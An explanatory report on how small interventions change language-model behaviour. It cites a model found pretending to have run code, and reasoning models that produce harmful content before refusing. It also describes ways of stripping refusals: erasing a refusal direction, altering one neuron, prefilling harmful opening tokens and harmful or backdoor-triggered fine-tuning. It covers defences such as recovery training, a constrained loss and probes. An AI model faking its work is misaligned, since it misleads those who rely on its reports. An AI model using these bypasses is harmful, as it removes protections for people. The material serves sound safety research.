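# How small a change can redirect a language model, and whether that helps defenders or attackers

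## How a small change to a model is counted and tested

A large language model is a program that continues text. The models behind chatbots and AI agents are trained further to follow instructions and to decline requests that could lead to harm. Researchers have found that surprisingly small changes can redirect this behaviour. They have replaced a few words at the start of a reply, altered one of the millions of quantities a model computes, trained a model on a handful of examples, and used a smaller model to guide a larger one. Some of these changes make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, while others stop it from refusing at all. Whether this helps developers who want simple safeguards or people who want an easy way around them depends on who has the access to make the change. It also depends on how the change is measured, because a change that is tiny by one measure can be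 large by another.

### How a model produces a reply

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. It converts every token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector the output of an attention component, which draws on earlier tokens, and the output of a bank of neurons, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Each choice depends on the tokens already there, so a different early token can change the rest of the reply.

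Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from a particular text, and they exist only while it processes that text. A neuron's output is one such number. A direction is a vector in the space of activations, and how far the activations extend along it can track a concept, such as whether a request is harmful. Steering means changing activations or token probabilities while the model runs, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, and its effects last because it changes the weights. In ablation, researchers remove one component of the computation to see what depends on it.

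A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions of the same kind. Developers fine-tune it into an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, so the aligned model inherits most of what the base model learned, including whatever it picked up about poisons or malicious code.

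### The units of smallness

Researchers count small changes in at least five units, none of which converts to another: the tokens they replace in a reply, the directions or neurons they alter, the examples they train on, the parameters they change, and the size of a helper model that steers a larger one.

The size of a change depends on what is counted, as the best-known case shows. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that erasing one direction from the activations of each of 13 open-weight chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. The direction is a single vector, but the program has to erase it in every layer and at every token. In a model with 32 layers, a request and reply that total 300 tokens require 9,600 of these operations, so the same change can be reported as one vector or as thousands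 of operations.

Parameter count is no more reliable as a measure. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), researchers taught a model invented words that call up a style of answer, such as a short one or one fit for a child. They trained only the new word's vector, which has 4,096 numbers. LoRA, the usual method for reducing the number of trained parameters, trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) and leaves the original ones unchanged. The adapter in this study had 3,407,872 parameters, 832 times as many as the new word. Yet for the short-answer style, one pass through the training examples took 50 minutes for the new word and 80 for the adapter, because the model still has to run its whole computation on every example, however few numbers are trained.

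Most of these counts omit search effort, meaning the data, computation and trial runs needed to find a small change that works. Arditi and colleagues chose their single vector from many candidates by testing them on separate validation requests. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, altered just one neuron, but they had to pick it out of hundreds of thousands or, in the largest model, more than two million, and they tested a shortlist before choosing it. Unlike the other units, search effort is needed only once, because a vector or the number of a neuron is easy to pass on.

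### Redirecting a model and teaching it something new

How much information a change must contain depends on what the model can already do. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits a latent ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. The distinction matters for safety, according to the paper, because people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability with minimal data and computation. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two, because it can rise in both cases.

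Excess description length estimates, in bits, how much generalizable information a model absorbs in training, and is meant to measure the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one. *Bits That Count* applies it to tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension and reports that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. A single example was sometimes enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result, counting the parameters trained instead of bits. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a model with only its initial training and the same model after full fine-tuning. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is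 still very few for a model with billions.

A small change that helps one model can fail to help a weaker one. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions recovered substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion parameters. Versions of the same model with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the model as well as on the examples. The solutions also came from another model, DeepSeek R1, and the count of 29 excludes the expense of building it.

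Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use this difference to help defenders. An auditor often cannot guess the prompt that would bring out a bad behaviour. Instead, they fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while updating only a random fraction of the adapter's parameters, then divide the resulting behaviour score by the score after training all of them. A high ratio suggests that the behaviour was there before the fine-tuning. They tested the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that a large automated search had found pretending to have run code. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trained, the ratio was 0.64 for faked code execution and 0.00 for two behaviours that the same search had failed to find, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. When all the parameters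 were trained, the model learned every behaviour and the contrast disappeared. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other techniques in a realistic audit, so its practical value is still unknown.

An aligned model can already both refuse and comply, so there is reason to expect that a small change can switch it either way. Teaching it knowledge that its training never contained should take a much larger change.

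### Who can make which change

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three grades. With black-box access, a person can send text and read the replies. Grey-box access adds limited extras, such as seeing token probabilities and fine-tuning the model on one's own data. White-box access is full access, including the ability to change activations. A person needs white-box access to edit a direction or a neuron, but only a fine-tuning service to train the model on new examples.

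Anyone with suitable hardware has white-box access to an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Fine-tuning such a model no longer requires owning the hardware. Thinking Machines offers a paid training service named Tinker, which The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* describes as a tool for people who do not want to manage the infrastructure themselves. By December 2025, Tinker's customers could train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

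By contrast, access to hosted models, which run on their provider's servers, has narrowed. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Token probabilities are also scarce. Microsoft's list of unsupported settings for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts includes the one that returns these probabilities and the one that lets a user shift them. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message to the same effect, although GPT-5.1 appears to have been an exception.

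Most people therefore have only text access to the strongest hosted models. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often limit outside evaluators to black-box access too, and give them days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. A hobbyist with an open-weight model can run experiments that these evaluators could not.

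### Scoring the result

The usual score for a change that weakens refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A model that refuses everything scores zero but is useless, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For example, when Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to a model's activations instead of erasing it, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Measuring utility, or performance on ordinary tasks, reveals what else an intervention has damaged. The cruder version of the single-neuron change lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 8.8 percentage points, while a refined version lowered them by 0.6, although both are described as "one neuron" changes.

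The person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success is called the judge. The simplest judge is a program that looks for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology. Kazemi and colleagues rejected it because a model may apologize and then supply the harmful content, or may decline without using a stock phrase. They instead used two other common types, a classifier trained to flag unsafe text and a general-purpose language model given written grading instructions.

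These judges can disagree about the same reply. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while another classifier and a model judge accepted it as parody. A phrase matcher looks only for refusals, so it would count any such joke as a successful attack.

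Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by giving eight judges identical replies from two Llama models. For one attack method, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One classifier rated the older model more than twice as vulnerable as the newer one, while another rated the newer model as more vulnerable. The same set of grades from 1 to 5 gave a success rate of 4.6% when 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. The human labels came from one person, the paper's first author, so they are a reference point rather than the truth, but the spread among the judges does not depend on them. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

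The arithmetic of such errors is simple. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts. The expected score is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A comparison between two systems can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both, because it may make different kinds of mistakes on each. Suppose that α is 0.5 for both systems and that the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. The scores could still be 0.60 and 0.46. The score would be 0.60, for instance, if the judge caught 90% of the successes and counted 30% of the failures as successes.

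An attack can also score higher because it gets more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first method had sampled 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the second had sampled one. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. Poorly chosen test requests can make scores misleading as well. In another widely used comparison, some supposedly harmful requests asked for things like tips on adult dating apps, which a model could answer without breaking any sensible rule.

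These problems are worst when effects are small or two systems have similar scores. Wan and colleagues compared the weak attack with removal of the refusal direction, and removal was far more effective according to all eight judges. But on the same replies from the newer Llama model, the gap was 58 percentage points according to one judge and 91 according to another.

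## Swapping a few tokens between a base model and its trained version

Each token in a reply depends on those before it, so swapping a few tokens between two models can show which choices account for the difference in their behaviour. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two versions of it trained further in mathematics. They measured how much the training had changed the model's probabilities at each position in a reply, then swapped tokens between the models to find out how many of the changes mattered.

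Both versions were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the tokens of successful solutions more probable and those of failed solutions less probable. One version, SimpleRL, was trained with a recipe that keeps the model fairly close to its starting point. The other was trained with DAPO, a recipe with looser limits on how far the probabilities can move.

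The main test was a set of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Each model attempted every problem 32 times. The base model was correct in 8.2% of attempts, the SimpleRL version in 25.5% and the DAPO version in 44.8%.

### Measuring the change at each position

Qwen Pilot's plain-language summary, *Sparse but Critical* (2026), explains why the team compares the two models' next-token probabilities rather than their parameters. Parameters are hard to interpret, whereas the probabilities a model assigns to the next token, given any text, describe its behaviour completely. Both models read the same reply, written by the trained version, and each assigns probabilities to the next token at every position.

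Jensen–Shannon divergence expresses the difference between two such lists as a single number. Let P be the base model's probabilities, Q the trained model's, and M the average of the two. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL(P ‖ M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P × ln(P / M) over all tokens. The result is 0 if the lists are identical and ln 2, or about 0.693, if they have no token in common. It does not matter which model comes first.

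Suppose that only three tokens can come next:

| Token | Base model (P) | Trained model (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| But | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two halves of the formula are

KL(P ‖ M) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.090

KL(Q ‖ M) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.097

and their average is about 0.093. If training had moved only five percentage points from "So" to "Wait", instead of forty, the divergence would be about 0.0015.

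The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO version and more than 98% for the SimpleRL version. The method could have inflated these shares, because Meng and colleagues calculated the divergence using only the tokens each model could draw from when generating text, which were the most probable ones that together held 70% of the probability. If both models give the same token more than 70%, the divergence is exactly zero, even if one gives it 75% and the other 99%. However, when the researchers repeated the calculation with all the tokens, the probabilities still barely differed between the models at the great majority of positions.

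The change also looks smaller as a percentage of all positions than as a percentage of the positions where several next tokens were plausible. At most of the unchanged positions, the base model was already confident about the next token. Many of these tokens were numerals, operators and other fixed parts of a formula.

### Where the changes fall

On average, the divergence was highest at the beginning of a reply, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual replies varied widely, with isolated peaks throughout. The word alone did not reliably predict where the peaks would be. "The" was among the most common tokens at strongly changed positions, but the models hardly differed at most of its occurrences.

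Training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, that token already ranked first in the base model, and training changed only the probabilities. About 5% of the newly top-ranked tokens under DAPO had a probability below 1% in the base model, compared with almost none under SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues leave open whether these rare changes contribute disproportionately to the improvement.

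Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found much the same in four other pairs of models. The base and trained models' most probable tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained model's choice ranked second in the base model's list on average. The training seems mainly to have selected among continuations that the base model could already produce, which is closer to eliciting an ability than to teaching a new one.

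### Swapping tokens in both directions

Small changes in probability could still add up to a large effect, so the measurements alone do not show that the few large changes produce the higher scores. The swapping experiment tests this directly. One model writes the reply and the other supplies tokens at selected positions:

1. Both models read the problem and the reply so far, and each calculates its probabilities for the next token.
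2. The program calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lists.
3. If the divergence is above a fixed threshold, the program draws the next token from the second model. Otherwise it draws from the model that is writing the reply.
4. The program adds the token to the text that both models read, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends or reaches about 8,000 tokens.

In forward swapping, the base model writes and the trained model supplies replacement tokens. Reverse swapping exchanges their roles. To see how the effect builds up, the researchers also stopped swapping after a set number of tokens and let the writing model finish alone.

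On AIME 2024, inserting about 38 tokens from the SimpleRL version, or 3.9% of the reply, raised the base model's accuracy from 8.2% to over 25%. In the other direction, about 29 tokens from the base model, or 5% of the reply, brought the trained version back down to the base model's level. The DAPO version needed 280 tokens going forward and 173 in reverse. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 2025 examination:

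| Examination and trained version | Direction | Changed tokens per reply | Share of reply | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| 2024, DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
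| 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| 2025, DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

These counts exclude swaps in which the second model supplied the same token the first would have written. Including them raises the 38 tokens to 75 and the 280 to 410. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect.

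Part of the forward result follows from the rule itself. With a threshold of zero, the program would use the trained model wherever the two lists differed at all, and the replies would be statistically identical to the trained model's. For a version of the rule that uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, Meng and colleagues prove that

KL(mixed replies ‖ trained model's replies) ≤ ε × N,

where ε is the threshold and N is the expected number of positions without a swap. The guarantee is weak in practice. With a threshold of 0.03 and 950 such positions, the limit is 28.5, which allows the replies to be very different. The proof therefore explains why accuracy should approach the trained model's as the threshold falls, but only the experiment could show that so few swaps would be enough.

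In the experiment by Akgül and colleagues, the models always wrote the most probable token, and the program replaced the base model's token wherever the trained model's differed. This reproduces the trained model's reply word for word, so the accuracy had to be the same. Their control is more informative. When the program inserted random alternatives from the base model's 20 most probable tokens instead of the trained model's choices, the results were no better than the unaltered base model's and often worse.

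The position of the swapped tokens also matters. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, replaced some of the tokens from a base model with 0.6 billion parameters with tokens from a reasoning model with 8 billion. Replacing about 4% of tokens, at the positions where the two models disagreed most, raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 13.0% to 29.1%. Replacing 25% at random positions gave 26.4% accuracy, and replacing the same share concentrated at the start of the reply gave 25.7%.

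### How one token redirects a solution

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the effect of single swaps in replies from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They insert the trained model's most probable token wherever it differs from the base model's.

The problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation has two families of solutions, with 51 and 67 pairs, and the reply added them to get 118. At that point, the base model's most probable token would have started a new heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". After the swap, the base model wrote most of a check for pairs in both families itself. It found that (0, 0) had been counted twice and corrected the answer to 117. The base model failed in all 16 attempts without swaps and succeeded in 10 with them.

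Inserting "Wait" does not always help. On a problem about a rhombus, it led the base model to raise a justified doubt about the position of the diagonals, but the model kept its mistaken assumption and got the answer wrong. When Zhang and colleagues forced "Wait" into the base model's replies by a fixed rule, accuracy over 120 AIME problems fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

Swapping about 4% of tokens, by contrast, raised accuracy on those problems to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Every reply produced this way began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing only that word and letting the base model write the rest raised accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain, so most of the benefit came from later swaps. The swapped replies averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

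### The cost of finding the tokens

Swapping even a few tokens takes a lot of computation, because the program has to run both models at every step to decide whether to swap. Zhang and colleagues needed 7.3 to 7.9 hours on a data-centre graphics processor to produce 16 replies to each of 30 problems, using two models of only 4 billion parameters each.

Swapping tokens also requires an existing trained model, and the count of 38 tokens doesn't include the computation used to train it. Meng and colleagues report that training another model of 32 billion parameters with DAPO took more than 140,000 processor hours.

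Swapping tokens is mainly a way to measure where two models differ. It has limited practical use for defenders and attackers, because anyone who can insert one model's tokens to add or undo the effects of training could run that model instead. Swapping in either direction also requires token probabilities, which few hosted models provide.

Finding the positions may take much less compute, because the base model's own uncertainty is a good guide to them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, uncertainty was higher at a strongly changed position than at another position about 95% of the time. Akgül and colleagues used the trained model's token wherever the base model's uncertainty passed a threshold. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one of their four model pairs and improved on the base model for the others. Nudging, a method in which a small model guides a larger one, also uses uncertainty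 to decide when to intervene. But uncertainty only shows where to make a change, and in these experiments the token still came from the trained model.

Developers can learn the right tokens from the base model's own successes and failures, without an expensively trained model. Akgül and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solved. They trained a small adapter to favour the choices made in correct solutions and avoid those made in incorrect ones, but only at positions where the base model was uncertain. For Qwen2.5-32B, this cost $25 and gave an average score of 44.0% on six mathematics tests. A version trained by conventional reinforcement learning, at an estimated cost of $103,000, scored 43.6%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the best conventionally trained version scored higher, at 48.5% against 47.2%. Still, the result suggests that finding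 the right tokens can be inexpensive when a program can check the answers and the model already succeeds some of the time.

### How far the small numbers generalize

Stronger training required more swaps. On AIME 2024, the DAPO version needed about seven times as many inserted tokens as the SimpleRL version, but these made up only twice the share of the reply because its replies were much longer (roughly 3,600 tokens compared with 1,000, inferred from the figures).

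The result also depends on how the program selects positions. Meng and colleagues used thresholds from 0.03 to 0.1 for the Qwen models, depending on the version, exam and direction, and 0.002 for forward swaps with a Mistral model. Token-replacement tests in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) recovered the trained model's accuracy with several selection measures. The change in the logarithm of a token's probability, which distinguishes increases from decreases while a divergence does not, needed the fewest replacements. The count of 38 tokens comes from one selection rule, and a better rule might need fewer.

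Other kinds of training may not produce such sparse changes. Meng and colleagues also examined a version of Qwen2.5-32B made by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained it on 42,000 examples of another model's reasoning. The supervised version differed from the base model at far more positions, throughout the reply, and more often favoured tokens to which the base model had assigned low probability. In a separate comparison using the same number of examples and training steps, supervised fine-tuning also changed the weights more. The total change, divided by the combined size of the weights before and after training, was 0.0035, compared with 0.0014 for reinforcement learning. They ran no swaps on the supervised version, so the number of tokens needed to reproduce or undo its training is unknown.

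All these accuracy figures come from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. None of the experiments measured whether a model refused a harmful request. The two behaviours may also depend on different parts of a reply, since refusal depends heavily on the opening tokens, while the gains in mathematics built up over dozens or hundreds of swaps. The finding that 38 tokens can recover an improvement in mathematics therefore can't be used to estimate how many it would take to add or remove a safeguard.

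## The first few tokens of a reply

An aligned model that refuses a harmful request usually does so in its first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two aligned models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The paper found that safety training had changed these opening tokens far more than the rest of the reply, and named the problem shallow safety alignment. Researchers have since tried to make safety training affect more of the reply.

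### Comparing aligned models with their base models

Qi and colleagues first tested how much a refusing opening alone reduces harmful replies. The base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests when the models wrote the whole reply. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models learn from ordinary text, before any safety training, that a sentence that begins as a refusal normally continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its replies begin.

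To find out whether real safety training works this way, the researchers compared the aligned and base models position by position. Both models had to read the same harmful replies, so the team had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed answer all 330 requests. At each position k they calculated

KL(π_aligned(· | x, y<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y<k)),

where x is the request, y<k is the part of the harmful reply before position k, and each π is a model's list of probabilities for the next token. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the token-swapping experiments, applied directly to the two models instead of to their average.

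For both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After several tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions were close to the base model's. This is a weakness because a model that has begun a harmful reply, for whatever reason, tends to continue it.

Tests that only sample complete replies can miss the problem. The probability of a harmful reply h is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token:

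π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h>₁ | x, h₁).

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is still 1. The model then passes the test although it has learned nothing about stopping.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues point to the training data as the cause. People who write example replies don't start to answer a harmful request and then refuse halfway. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes the model for replies it writes itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a bad opening, so it has little chance to learn how to recover from one.

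Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the mathematics of training also contributes. A training step raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. After "I cannot help with", a base model already gives a high probability to the rest of the refusal, so training on the later tokens of an example refusal raises their scores only slightly. They prove that if the base model is nearly certain of every later token, both supervised fine-tuning and preference training mainly change the early ones. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. The proof therefore describes an idealized case, and in practice the later tokens still provide some training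 signal.

Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that the training signal vanishes beyond the point where a reply's harmfulness is decided. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also attribute the problem to a training signal that weakens as the reply goes on. If these accounts are right, longer example refusals would help little, and the training data would need examples in which the model has to change course late in a reply.

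### Training a model to recover

The first remedy that Qi and colleagues tested uses such examples. Each one combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful reply h, and a refusal r that follows immediately, often in mid-sentence. The model learns to produce the refusal despite the bad start. The training minimizes

α × E[−log π(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log π(y′ | x′)],

where E denotes an average over the training examples. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more probable after k harmful tokens. The second covers ordinary instructions x′, paired with the answers y′ that the model gave before this training, and it discourages changes to the model's normal behaviour. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. In half of the cases k was zero, which gave a plain refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100.

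They used only 256 harmful requests, none of which appeared in the tests. Because Meta had not published its safety training process, they couldn't build recovery into it from the start and instead fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rate fell in every test:

| Test | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
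| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many samples with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

GPT-4 judged the replies, and only those it gave the highest harmfulness score, 5 out of 5, counted as successes. The model lost little utility. Its answers to ordinary instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Its divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as intended. The improvement was smallest for optimized text in the request, which the training examples did not include.

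Recovery training has since spread to reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* that these models are also sensitive to how their reasoning begins. When four models had to continue from 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, their safety scores fell by an average of 36.4%.

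RECAP, a method from Peng and colleagues, starts the model off with flawed reasoning on half of the safety-related training prompts. The reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and needlessly cautious for harmless ones. The reward depends on the final answer, so to score well the model has to abandon the reasoning it was given. Compared with reinforcement learning on the same data without the flawed starts, RECAP raised the share of safe answers after a flawed start from 79.2% to 98.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters. It also reduced over-refusal. The share of helpful answers on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 78.0% to 91.9%. Mathematics scores were the same or slightly better.

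When Peng and colleagues trained a model with a flawed start on every harmful request, it was less safe than when only some requests had one, because it never practised starting well by itself. Their reward does not score the reasoning, so a model could produce harmful content there and then refuse in the final answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the method by scoring the reasoning too.

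### Holding the opening tokens in place

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless, and Qi and colleagues found that it changes the opening tokens most. An aligned model tends to start ordinary answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in many datasets go straight to the answer. This mismatch causes large updates at the first few positions, which may disturb refusals because they also begin there. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 training steps, but had reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

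Their second remedy is a training loss that limits how far each position can move:

L = −E Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log rₜ), with rₜ = π_θ(yₜ | x, y<ₜ) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y<ₜ).

Here yₜ is the example's token at position t, π_θ is the model in training and π_aligned is the original aligned model. The ratio rₜ measures how much more probable π_θ makes the token than π_aligned does. σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which flattens out for large values, so raising the ratio further brings less and less benefit. The constant βₜ sets how soon this flattening happens at each position, and the factor 2/βₜ keeps the first updates the same size as in ordinary fine-tuning.

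The effect is easier to see in the updates. The loss multiplies the ordinary update at each position by

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ).

At the start of training the two models are identical, so rₜ is 1 and the weight is 1. If training then makes a token ten times as probable, the weight with β = 2 falls to 2/(1 + 100), or about 0.02, and learning at that position almost stops. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89. If a token becomes less probable than it was in the original model, the weight rises above 1 and training pushes the token's probability back up more strongly.

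Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, ordinary loss | Attack success, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
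| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7% | 50.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7% | 37.4% |

The largest drop was in mathematics, at 4.3 percentage points, although a Gemma model's score on the same task did not fall. Constraining every position equally worked much worse. With β at 0.1 at every position, fine-tuning on harmful examples still produced an attack success rate of 86.2%. With β at 2 throughout, that rate was 0.5%, but the mathematics score fell to 2.1%.

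The constrained loss offers no protection while the two models are identical, so a few large early steps can damage the model's refusals before the constraint takes hold. Qi and colleagues therefore increased the size of the updates gradually over the first 10 steps. Without this warm-up, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. For harmless data, the warm-up accounted for most of the benefit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries with a warm-up gave an attack success rate of 3.8%, close to the full method's 3.2%.

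A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can require this training loss for all its customers' runs. The loss doesn't protect an open-weight model, because people who train their own copy choose the loss themselves.

### Rereading the model's own safety signal

Both remedies change how developers train a model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and checks the reply as the model writes it. The method relies on the fixed tokens that a chat program inserts to mark the start of the assistant's turn. During safety training, refusals directly follow these tokens, and the model's activations there come to reflect whether the preceding text is harmful. If the program inserts the tokens again in the middle of a reply, the model computes a new assessment of everything written so far.

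The program makes the check at regular intervals on a temporary branch of the reply, so the user never sees the inserted tokens. One version of the method, called rethinking, lets the model write up to 20 tokens on this branch. If they contain a refusal, the program shows it to the user and stops. Otherwise it discards the branch and continues the reply. The other version passes the activations at an inserted token to a probe, a simple linear classifier, without generating any more text on the branch, and stops the reply if the probe flags it as harmful.

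Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, and sampled each reply every 25 tokens. The probe classified more than 99.5% of unseen samples correctly for every model family they tried. Probes on the most recent token of the reply were consistently less accurate.

They then tested replies that already contained long harmful passages. With 25 harmful tokens in place, refusal rates on one set of requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10% for unmodified open-weight models. The results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens, across four sets of requests, show how the defences compare:

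| Defence | Harmful replies stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% |

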